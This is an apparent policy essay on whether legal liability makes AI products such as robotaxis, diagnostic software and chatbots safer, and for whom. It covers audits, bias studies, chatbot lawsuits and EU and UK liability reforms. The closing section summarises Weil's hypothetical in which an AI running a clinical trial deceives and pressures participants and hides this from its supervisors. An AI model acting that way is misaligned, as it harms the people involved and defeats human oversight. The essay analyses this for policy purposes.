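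The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's crash record, because both comparisons leave out freeways. It also concerns a danger that would be slow to show up in claims. In June, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis to stop them from entering construction zones. NHTSA had cited 13 cases in two months. Suppose each entry has a one in 5,000 chance of killing a worker, and that a death would be a $10 million loss. The expected harm from the 13 entries is then $26,000, but there is a 99.7% chance that they lead to no death, and so to no death claim. A firm would account for this risk if it included possible lawsuits in its expected liability, but would probably miss it if it waited for claims.

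Tort law may still have influenced Waymo, since a company that ignored a known danger would risk punitive damages after a death. But regulatory pressure explains the recall and the freeway pauses much better, because they followed official action and there were no injuries to sue over. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes another regulatory penalty that doesn't depend on an injury. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its self-driving cars enter a restricted area during a public safety incident.

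### Separating safer care from safer records

In medicine, an auditor has no count like NHTSA's, and most negligent injuries never lead to a claim. To find those injuries, the auditor has to have independent doctors review a random sample of records without telling the doctors who sued or what software the hospital used.

Double reading shows why this is necessary. In the experiment described earlier, it cut the share of participants who sided with the patient from 75% to 53%. If every patient sued and real juries behaved that way, a hospital that adopted double reading would pay about 29% less even if it missed as many bleeds as before.

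An auditor can use this to interpret a fall in payments. Suppose payments fell by 40% after the change, to 60% of their original level. Better-looking records alone would have reduced them to 71%. Because 60% is about 15% lower than 71%, the remaining fall would suggest about 15% fewer missed bleeds, if patients sued as often as before and received similar amounts. The auditor should then check that estimate against the scans.

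The check needs a large sample. If radiologists miss a bleed in 1% of scans, reviewers would need about 15,000 scans from before the change and 15,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.7%. A small hospital may need to combine its records with others'.

The count of harm should include harm from extra tests. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or treatment mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. It may prevent some missed diagnoses, but it also exposes healthy people to radiation, biopsies and worry. A hospital that lowered an alarm threshold could have fewer claims and fewer missed cancers yet do more harm overall, as in the earlier example of 100,000 people.

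The most useful comparison would be between similar patients who have the same doctors but different rights to sue.

| Patients who can sue | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| They get more tests and have better health afterward | Liability reduced harm |
| They get more tests and have the same health afterward | Liability paid for tests that didn't help |
| They get the same tests and have the same health afterward | Liability had little effect, or doctors treat everyone as if they might sue |

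The last possibility is a serious weakness of this design, because comparing patients within a hospital will hide the effect if doctors form one set of habits for all their patients. In that case, the auditor should also look for a change in the law that affected every patient at one hospital and none at another.

### When the law removes claims

No-fault car insurance offers a similar test. Injured people claim from their own insurer, and the law limits when they can sue the other driver, so lawsuits can fall sharply even if there are just as many crashes. The state comparisons that Trout cited were inconclusive about whether no-fault insurance affects accident rates.

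That result doesn't mean liability has no effect on self-driving fleets. Human drivers who take fewer precautions may get hurt, so they have a good reason to drive carefully even where nobody can sue. A company's engineers don't face that danger when they set a braking rate. Removing liability might therefore change a fleet's behavior more than a person's. A legislature that limits claims against self-driving companies should require them to report all injuries, because a fall in claims after the law takes effect would not show whether the cars had become safer.

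### Chatbots after wrongful-death suits

Lawsuits over deaths have preceded visible changes to chatbots, but the dates can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

| Company | Lawsuit | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters | In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. | In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. |
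| OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT | In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued over his suicide. | In September 2025, it introduced parental controls. |

The timing fits a response to liability, especially at OpenAI, where the controls came roughly a month after the suit. But there were other pressures at nearly the same time. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Both companies also faced heavy press coverage.

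To find out whether harm fell, an auditor would need rates of self-harm among users of the same age before and after each change. A count of dangerous replies would help, but a safer reply doesn't always prevent an injury. The auditor would also have to follow people who left. Suppose 60% of the teenagers a company shut out moved to another chatbot with twice the risk, and the rest stopped using chatbots. Chatbot harm to those teenagers would rise by 20%, while the company's liability for new injuries to teenagers would fall almost to zero.

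### When claims and injuries fall together

Waymo's claims and crashes probably fell together for two reasons. Human drivers are mainly responsible for more than half of the crashes they are in, so preventing 91% of those crashes would cut the total by about half even if nothing else improved. The same precautions also prevent some crashes that other drivers would cause, because a car that watches in every direction and never gets tired can avoid some careless drivers.

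Medicine usually lacks the first advantage. One estimate for Utah and Colorado is that 2.5% of negligent injuries lead to claims. At that rate, a hospital that prevented 90% of the injuries that lead to claims, and no others, would reduce negligent injuries by only about 2%. Liability can still prevent many more injuries if the hospital doesn't know who will sue, because it then has to protect every patient to avoid a few claims. Software that predicts lawsuits or appeals would weaken that protection.

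Even where claims and injuries both fell, liability may not have been the cause. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's self-driving programs. A company that expects one bad crash to end its business has a much stronger reason to prevent crashes than the damages it would pay. Cruise and Waymo also faced the same California liability law, yet their early crash rates appear to have differed.

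An auditor can look for signs that liability influences Waymo's software by studying the crashes Waymo is least likely to pay for. For each major software release, the auditor should compare how often other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind with how often Waymo's cars hit someone else. If both rates keep falling, Waymo is probably trying to reduce more than its own liability. If only the second rate falls, the auditor should simulate the rear-end crashes with the Waymo car braking more gently or moving forward earlier. Liability becomes a plausible explanation if those changes would have prevented many of the crashes with few drawbacks, and Waymo knew about the changes but didn't make them.

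## Check who is protected

A count of all injuries shows whether harm has fallen, but not for whom. To test whether a system favors people who are likely to sue or to recover large sums, an auditor can compare cases with similar expected harm but different expected liability.

| System | Alike in | Different in | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Road layout, traffic, number of people on foot | Neighborhood income | Speed, distance kept from pedestrians, wait for remote help |
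| Diagnostic software | Disease and its stage, age, scanner | Private insurance or Medicaid | Threshold, missed disease, second readings |
| Claims software | Injury and medical bills | Whether the claimant has a lawyer | Offer, review by a senior employee |
| Chatbot | Seriousness of a false statement | Whether the person has threatened to sue | Days until the statement stops |

If the detail that differs is an input to the software, the auditor can change only that detail and rerun the case. To compare human review and speed of correction, the auditor has to match real cases from the firm's records.

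The auditor should first check that expected liability differs within each pair. High earners usually recover more in damages, but studies disagree about whether poor people claim less often. If a hospital's Medicaid patients claim as often as its privately insured patients and receive as much, comparing the two groups cannot reveal an effect of liability.

For each case, the auditor needs

- the software version, its raw score and the threshold that applied;
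- the true outcome, from a source the firm doesn't control;
- the person's age, zip code and type of insurance;
- whether the person had a lawyer, and from what date;
- who reviewed the output, and for how long;
- the dates of the first complaint and of the correction.

Published studies will supply little of this information. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews how studies of radiology products report results by sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Even complete reporting on those characteristics would leave out insurance and legal representation. An auditor also needs about 3,800 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 12%.

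### Separate liability from training data

A model can make more errors on one group simply because its training data included few people from that group. To estimate how much of the gap in error rates comes from ordinary training data, an auditor can run research models on the same cases. Nobody sells these models, so their developers had no malpractice claims to worry about.

| Share of disease missed | Medicaid | Private insurance | Gap |
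|---|---|---|---|
| Research models | 24% | 20% | 4 points |
| Vendor's product | 24% | 14% | 10 points |

Ordinary data might explain 4 of the vendor's 10 points. The other 6 need an explanation specific to the vendor. It may have trained its product mostly on scans from hospitals with few Medicaid patients, or it may have known about both groups' errors and fixed only those that led to claims. The vendor's training records and its list of corrected errors should help the auditor tell which.

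### The names ChatGPT would not output

In the clearest direct case, users found in late 2024 that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica attributed this to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it. The names were Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI had just lifted a block on a sixth, David Mayer.

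According to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), many of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, and Hood, an Australian mayor, settled with OpenAI out of court. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) describes how the chatbot first defamed Turley, a law professor, and then, for more than a year, gave an error to anyone who asked about him.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that OpenAI blocked the names to avoid nuisance legal threats. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, was more cautious, telling reporters that legal trouble "might be a consideration" (Deccan Herald). A privacy request or a simple mistake could also put a name on the list. Training data can't explain the blocks, because a model doesn't learn a hard-coded list; someone has to add the names.

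The filter seems designed more to avoid legal claims than to prevent harm. It worked only in the consumer app, so other companies' products built on OpenAI's models could still repeat a false accusation. It also blocked true statements about the person, and any statement about someone else with the same name. It didn't protect people who hadn't complained. The case shows special treatment for people who complain, but nothing suggests that OpenAI considered anyone's wealth.

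These tests date from late 2024, so an auditor should repeat them on the current version. The auditor could ask the same questions about Hood and about 100 other mayors with similar press coverage. If ChatGPT makes false accusations only about mayors who never complained, the unequal protection continues. If it rarely makes them about anyone, ChatGPT has improved in general and the filter matters much less.

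### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was spreading false claims about him. Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that he found out because someone posted examples online. He sued in April 2025, alleging among other things that the chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the U.S. Capitol. In his complaint, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Libel Suit by Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Against Meta Settles*, he said the false statements continued for nine months after he first asked Meta to stop.

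The two sides settled later in 2025. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that, as part of the agreement, Starbuck began advising Meta on how to prevent bias in its AI. By his account, the lawsuit worked after months of requests had failed, and it also gave him influence over how the chatbot treats other people. They may benefit if his advice leads Meta to reduce false statements in general. But a single settlement can't show how Meta treats people who have the same complaint but don't sue. To find out, an auditor would need Meta's records of other complaints.

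### Why correction by complaint is unequal

A firm that treats every complaint equally can still give more protection to groups that are more likely to complain. Suppose a chatbot makes equally damaging false statements about 100 public figures and 900 private individuals. Forty of the public figures find out and complain, but only nine of the private individuals do. If the firm corrects every statement that someone complains about, 82% of the people it helps are public figures, although they are only 10% of the victims.

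To complain, a person has to discover the error, know whom to contact and keep asking. Public figures such as Starbuck have followers who notice false statements, and some have lawyers. A private individual may lose a job offer without learning that the employer consulted a chatbot.

An auditor who measures how quickly a firm corrects errors should include the errors it has not yet fixed. Suppose the firm resolves all ten complaints from people with lawyers, but only two of ten from everyone else, and each correction takes ten days. The average time for completed corrections is then ten days in both groups, and the unequal treatment appears only when the auditor counts the eight open complaints. The auditor should also check whether the firm fixed the cause of an error or only the case in the complaint, because fixing the cause also helps people who never complained.

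### Pedestrian detectors miss more children

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight publicly available pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. They labeled people as male or female and as children or adults, and used existing skin-tone labels for one American collection. These are the average shares of pedestrians the detectors missed.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap |
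|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 points |
| Women and men, by day | 17.3% | 17.2% | 0.1 points |
| Women and men, at night | 36.6% | 33.2% | 3.4 points |
| Darker and lighter skin | 29.7% | 30.2% | −0.4 points |

The average skin-tone gap was not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap, and they missed people with lighter skin more often. Some earlier research found the opposite, so an auditor should test the detector in the actual car instead of relying on a general result.

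The age gap was much more consistent. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, even though the images included only 591 children. A gap this large needs an explanation, although a miss in one photograph doesn't mean there would be a collision. A car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many images in a row, and the car may also have laser sensors.

Liability is a poor explanation for why detection systems miss children more often than adults. A badly injured child can lose a lifetime of earnings, and courts usually expect less care from a young child than from an adult, so a firm has a strong financial reason to detect children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes how to test this kind of explanation by comparing miss rates among pedestrians who appear equally tall in the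 image. If children and adults of the same apparent height have similar miss rates, size explains most of the gap.

### Chest X-ray models miss more disease in some groups

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling about 707,000 X-rays and measured how often the models labeled sick patients as healthy. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the models made this error more often for patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid.

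Those groups include people whom a hospital might expect to get less money from a lawsuit, so liability could produce a similar pattern. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues think the disparities probably come from the data. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so the models could learn both the software's mistakes and the radiologists'. Doctors already miss more disease in some of these groups.

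*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in a model that learned from X-rays and reports without separate disease labels. It compared the model with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. For three conditions where the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. Disease labels are therefore not the only possible source of these gaps.

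Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, investigated where the gaps arise. A model can be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in one group, or it can rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group lower scores overall. In the second case, using the same threshold for both groups leads to fewer false alarms and more missed disease in the lower-scoring group.

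The second explanation fit better for race. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in how well they ranked patients within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But false-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model found 70% of disease in white patients and 50% in Hispanic patients. It also raised false alarms for 28% of healthy white patients and 13% of healthy Hispanic patients.

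For insurance, age explained most of the difference.

| Patients compared within each hospital | Typical gap in false alarms | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages together | 8.9 points | 2.0 points | 116 of 117 |
| Within the same age band | 6.3 points | 5.4 points | 18 of 117 |

Medicare patients are mostly over 60, and most other patients are younger. An auditor who compared insurance groups without matching on age could easily mistake an age difference for a preference for privately insured patients. But matching makes the groups smaller, so a real difference is harder to detect. And because older patients file claims less often, matching on age could hide an effect of liability that works through age, so the auditor should test age separately.

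Unequal error rates alone don't prove that liability caused them. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the trained image-reading part of the model with a random, untrained one and found nearly the same racial gap in false alarms, typically 9.3 points compared with 9.2 for the public models. No vendor had tuned the version with the untrained part to avoid lawsuits. Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group also did not remove the gap.

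An auditor can still investigate a shared threshold, because a vendor or hospital can change it without retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that small groups provide too little data to set separate thresholds accurately, and that racial categories have unclear boundaries. But if a hospital knew about several gaps and adjusted the threshold only for the group that had sued, liability would be the most likely reason.

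### What a system can tell about wealth

Most AI systems have no data on who is wealthy, which is the simplest objection to the idea that AI protects the wealthy. A planner that receives only a pedestrian's position, size and speed cannot calculate that person's lost earnings. A car that brakes earlier also protects everyone in front of it. Waymo's 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians probably protected many people who were unlikely to sue.

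The objection is weaker in medicine. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from normal X-rays whether patients under 65 had public or private insurance. Given one patient of each type, the best model ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, predictions from age, race and sex together reached only about 59%. The model may have detected signs of patients' health and living conditions, or differences in equipment. The result shows that an X-ray contains some information about insurance, but not that any diagnostic product uses it.

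Language models can give different medical answers when a description mentions the patient's wealth. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarizes an experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing the patient's personal details but not the symptoms. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. Fear of lawsuits could produce that pattern in a hospital, but the models could also have learned it from text about who gets scans. Chinese models are sensitive to income too, and American malpractice law is an unlikely reason for that. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, changing a patient's details moved the correct diagnosis up or down one model's list in 11 of 19 cases, and income had an effect in eight.

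Driving software could have the same problem if developers use language models to make its decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote descriptions of 3,157 street scenes and changed only how they described the pedestrian. One model, Qwen-3, typically stopped about 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as paralyzed. Its decisions also varied with whether the pedestrian was described as wealthy or poor. The other three models nearly always stopped. None of the four was driving a real car, so the result is a reason to test such systems but doesn't show how robotaxis behave on the road. Developers can reduce the risk by removing personal details before the model makes its decision.

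### People who would not sue on their own

Liability can also protect people who would never hire a lawyer. A class action against SafeRent changed how the company scores renters with housing vouchers, few of whom could have afforded to sue alone. Governments can act for people who don't know they have a claim. PBS reports that Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with states that accused it of contributing to a mental health crisis among teenagers. That case concerned social media, but it shows that harm to people who rarely sue can become expensive.

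Public enforcement can be slow. For example, states did not sue Meta until 2023. Class actions and public enforcers also do little for a person whose injury is unusual or who doesn't know that software caused it.

### Unequal protection without income data

A firm can protect people unequally without knowing anyone's income, through its choices about where to offer a service, where to try new software and which complaints to handle first.

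Suppose two streets each have 100 near misses a year between robotaxis and pedestrians. Residents report 20 on one street and two on the other. If the company investigates only streets with more than ten reports, it will fix only the first, even though the cars' logs would show just as many near misses on the second. An auditor can rank streets once by logged near misses and once by residents' reports, then check which ranking better predicts where the company made changes. If the ranking by reports predicts the changes better, the auditor should also check whether the company responds faster when a lawyer writes.

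Where a company offers its service is harder to interpret. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that the benefits of well-tested medical AI went overwhelmingly to economically advantaged populations. The concentration score was 0.97, where 0 means equal benefits and 1 means complete concentration, though few studies were good enough to include. A simpler explanation than liability is that wealthier hospitals can afford more software. Liability alone might even lead a firm to favor places where injured people file fewer claims and receive less compensation.

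The order in which neighborhoods get new robotaxi software is a useful test of who is protected. If a company repeatedly tries new versions in poor neighborhoods first, and traffic, weather and road layout don't explain the choice, it may be putting its riskiest driving where mistakes cost it least. There is no public evidence that a company has done this.

### Grade the evidence in each domain

In the table, "shown" means direct evidence links better protection to a person's ability to bring a claim. "Plausible" means a firm has the motive and the means, but nobody has shown that it acted on them. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence that liability is the cause, or other explanations fit better.

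| Possible unequal protection | Grade | Evidence that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots protect people who complain of defamation | Shown for a few people | OpenAI's records giving another reason for the blocks |
| Chatbots protect wealthy people as such | Unsupported | Faster corrections for richer people with the same complaint |
| Self-driving cars drive more carefully around wealthy people | Unsupported | Different driving on matched streets in rich and poor areas |
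| Self-driving companies fix problems sooner in wealthy areas | Plausible | Repair dates that follow complaints instead of near misses |
| Diagnostic models miss more disease in some groups because of liability | Unsupported | A vendor's gap well above that of research models, with records linking it to claims |
| Hospitals give more human review to patients likely to sue | Plausible | Different rates of second reading for matched patients |
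| Hiring, lending and housing models favor wealthy people because of liability | Unsupported | Thresholds that change with a group's ability to sue |
| Claims software pays more to people likely to dispute an offer | Plausible | Higher valuations for matched claimants who have lawyers |

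## Choose a remedy for the gap that was found

A liability ratio can be low because few victims file claims, their claims fail, payments are small, or the firm has too little money to pay. A remedy for one of these problems may do little about the others.

Suppose an error costs each victim $100,000. One victim in ten files a claim, half of those claims succeed, and each successful claimant recovers the whole loss. Some possible reforms would have the following effects, ignoring defense costs.

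| Change | Liability ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 90% of claims succeed | 0.09 |
| 50% of victims claim | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.45 |
| Courts multiply damages by 20 | 1.00 |

Making fault easier to prove barely helps here, because nine in ten victims still don't claim. The multiplier closes the whole gap in theory, but it is easy to get wrong.

### When few victims claim

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. Miceli and Stone (2010), in *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages*, write the punitive part as

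*P* = *D* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

where *D* is the victim's loss and *q* is the probability of paying.

Suppose a missed diagnosis costs a patient $200,000, and one in eight such patients recovers that amount. The formula gives total damages of $1.6 million, of which $1.4 million is punitive. The hospital then expects to pay, on average, $200,000 per miss instead of $25,000. If a second reading costs $90,000 for each miss it prevents, the hospital now saves money by paying for it.

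However, a single multiplier doesn't protect all patients equally. Suppose half the patients belong to a group in which 20% recover damages and half to a group in which 5% do. The average is still one in eight. With damages multiplied by eight, the hospital expects to pay $320,000 for a miss in the first group and $80,000 for one in the second, so it would buy the second reading only for patients in the first group. To remove the difference, courts would have to multiply damages by 5 in the first group and by 20 in the second.

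A multiplier can also cause excess caution if it applies to only one kind of error. In the earlier cancer-screening example, the hospital expected to pay $5,000 for a miss that cost the patient $100,000, and $5 for a false alarm that cost $2,000. Multiplying damages for misses by 20 would raise the hospital's expected payment for a miss to the full $100,000 but leave its payment for a false alarm at $5. The cheapest threshold for the hospital would then fall from 0.1% to 0.005%. The hospital would refer all 100,000 people for more tests, and the harm to patients would rise from about $101 million to $198 million.

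Larger awards also attract more claims, as Miceli and Stone show. If damages were eight times as high and the share of patients who recover them doubled to one in four, the hospital would expect to pay $400,000 for each $200,000 loss. Each extra lawsuit also costs both sides money. Miceli and Stone conclude that the best level of punitive damages leaves firms paying somewhat less than the harm they cause, and that a cap can sometimes be justified. The higher damages would also give the hospital eight times as much to gain by keeping a patient from learning about a mistake.

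American courts look mainly at how badly the defendant behaved rather than using this formula, and they are wary of high multiples. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticizes the Supreme Court's decision in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, which limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. In the example, the same limit would allow $200,000 of the $1.4 million.

The evidence on safety is mixed. Miceli and Stone cite a study by Rubin and Shepherd that linked a stricter standard of proof for punitive damages to fewer accidental deaths. The link is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume larger awards always make people safer.

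Class actions and public enforcement avoid some of these problems because they count more victims' losses without anyone having to estimate how many victims would have claimed. The settlements with SafeRent and Meta show that such cases can change a product, though SafeRent's changes went little further than the plaintiffs' complaints. Businesses worry about the cost, and DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, objected that allowing collective product liability lawsuits, which outside investors could fund, would put companies in Germany at a disadvantage.

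### When damages follow income

A legislature can set a fixed payment for each type of injury, so that a firm pays the same for a retired person's broken spine as for a banker's. This matters mainly where a firm can tell rich victims from poor ones, for example by neighborhood or type of insurance.

Whether the gap needs correcting depends on how a regulator measures harm. If harm means money lost, the gap reflects a real difference, because injuring a high earner costs more. But if the same injury should count equally whoever suffers it, damages based on earnings give firms the wrong incentive.

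Fixed payments undercompensate people whose losses are unusually large, and they lose value if legislators don't raise them with inflation. At 3% inflation, a payment of $500,000 is worth about $277,000 in today's dollars after 20 years. A schedule can also make compensation depend on income again, as when American workers' compensation sets the payment for a lost hand or finger as a number of weeks' pay, which it often does.

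Another option is to separate what the firm pays from what the victim receives. Suppose one victim loses $3 million and another loses $1 million from the same injury. The firm could pay $2 million into a fund for each injury, and the fund would compensate each victim in full. The fund would run short if more of the victims were high earners than legislators expected.

A ban on race- and sex-based earnings tables is a narrower measure. Suppose the tables predict lifetime earnings of $1.6 million for an injured girl and $2.2 million for a boy. A combined table might give both $1.9 million. The ban would make no difference to an adult with an earnings record, and an expert could still use the parents' education to predict lower earnings for a child from a poor family. The ban removes one clear source of unequal damages, but there is little evidence on whether it changes how companies design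 products.

### When fault is hard to prove

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability makes cases easier to decide, because courts needn't work out what reasonable care means for a highly technical product. Strict liability also rewards safety research, because developers gain by finding new precautions. Under a negligence rule, they need only adopt established ones.

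The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies a form of strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that companies first put on the EU market or into service after December 8, 2026. Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Several provisions make this easier to prove.

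- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
- A manufacturer that controls updates is responsible for faulty ones and for failing to supply those needed for safety.

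The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

The directive also weakens the protection that a human supervisor gives a manufacturer. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed a third of the compensation because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. Under the directive, another person's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective car owes an injured bystander. The maker can try to recover some of the money from the driver, but it bears the risk that the driver can't pay.

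The directive's main gap is in the kinds of damage it covers, which are death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property and data. It does little for someone whom software wrongly rejects for a job or a loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling AI agents under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agents cause but not for money they lose.

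A separate AI liability directive would have made fault easier to prove in some of these claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability legislation in October. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

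Each country must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into law, so victims in late countries may have to rely on older law for now.

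There are no results yet, but differences between countries' laws offer a useful test. Most of the draft laws keep a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. An auditor could check whether companies test the same product more thoroughly for Finland than for Sweden, which keeps the defense, or release it later in Finland.

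The disclosure rule could also backfire by leading companies to record less, since they must hand over the evidence they have. The presumption for complex cases reduces the advantage of recording less but doesn't remove it. DIHK worries, by contrast, that companies could lose trade secrets in court if hearings aren't closed.

### When victims have to wait for the blame to be settled

A person hit by a self-driving car may wait years while its owner, manufacturer and software supplier blame each other. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this by making the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer then recovers what it can from whoever was responsible. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the payment.

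An insurer is also better placed than a victim to sue a manufacturer. Suppose a crash causes £5,000 of damage, and proving a software defect would cost £20,000. A victim would drop the case, but an insurer with 200 similar claims has £1 million at stake and can use the same evidence for all of them.

The manufacturer's incentive to reduce defects depends on how much insurers recover from it after paying claims. If they recover 80% of what they pay, the manufacturer bears most of the loss from its defects. If they recover 10%, car owners bear most of it through their premiums. An auditor should therefore ask insurers for their recovery rates as well as their payment times.

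The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorizing self-driving cars and makes a company responsible for how each one drives. In June 2025, the British government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. There will be little evidence on how well recovery works until insurers have handled many more claims.

### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims without anyone proving fault or even identifying the company responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models for AI. Because filing a claim is easier than suing, a fund can also collect information about injuries that never lead to lawsuits.

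A compensation fund's effect on safety depends on who pays into it. If ten vendors of diagnostic software contribute equally and one of them prevents $1 million of injuries, that vendor's contribution falls by only $100,000, so it would reject a fix that cost $200,000. Basing contributions on each vendor's record would solve this, but the fund would have to work out which product caused each injury. The American vaccine fund instead collects a flat tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

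If victims must give up the right to sue in return for payment, a flat contribution could leave a firm with less reason to be careful than before. Tran objects that taxpayers may have no good reason to cover private AI risks unless the technology clearly provides a public good, as vaccination does. The EU directive lets countries set up funds for victims who cannot collect from anyone liable, preferably without public money.

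### When the loss is more than the firm can pay

Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its expected payment is $500,000. If the law requires it to buy $450 million of insurance on top of its assets, at a price that reflects the risk, its expected cost rises to about $5 million.

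Compulsory insurance also ensures there is some money for victims. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that it works as an incentive only if the firm is liable. The premium must also depend on safety. If the insurer in the example based the premium on revenue alone, halving the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year but save the company only $250,000.

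Insurers may also refuse to sell the policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. CSIS argues that many businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure. If the law required insurance, uninsured activities would be illegal, and useful services could disappear along with dangerous ones. Weil accepts this result for the most powerful systems, arguing that a developer should not release a system if it can persuade neither an insurer nor its own investors to cover the risk.

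### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Insurance cannot cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too. Weil therefore proposes charging for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

In the main example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, then hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so Weil would award each injured participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

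The advantage of these punitive damages is that a company pays them while it still has money, and it can reduce them by making catastrophes less likely. But the amount depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. At 0.02%, the damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they write safety rules, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed.

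The example also leaves out the chance that a risky system never causes a smaller accident. If only one in ten equally dangerous releases led to a lawsuit over a smaller accident, companies would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would then require $20 billion in the one lawsuit, which could bankrupt many developers and bring back the original problem.

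Weil recognizes other limits. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and an award 200 times the compensation would be hard to defend under current law, so legislators might have to change the rules. Developers might also prevent small accidents in ways that do nothing to prevent catastrophes. The proposal also gives them a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need to be paired with a duty to report them.

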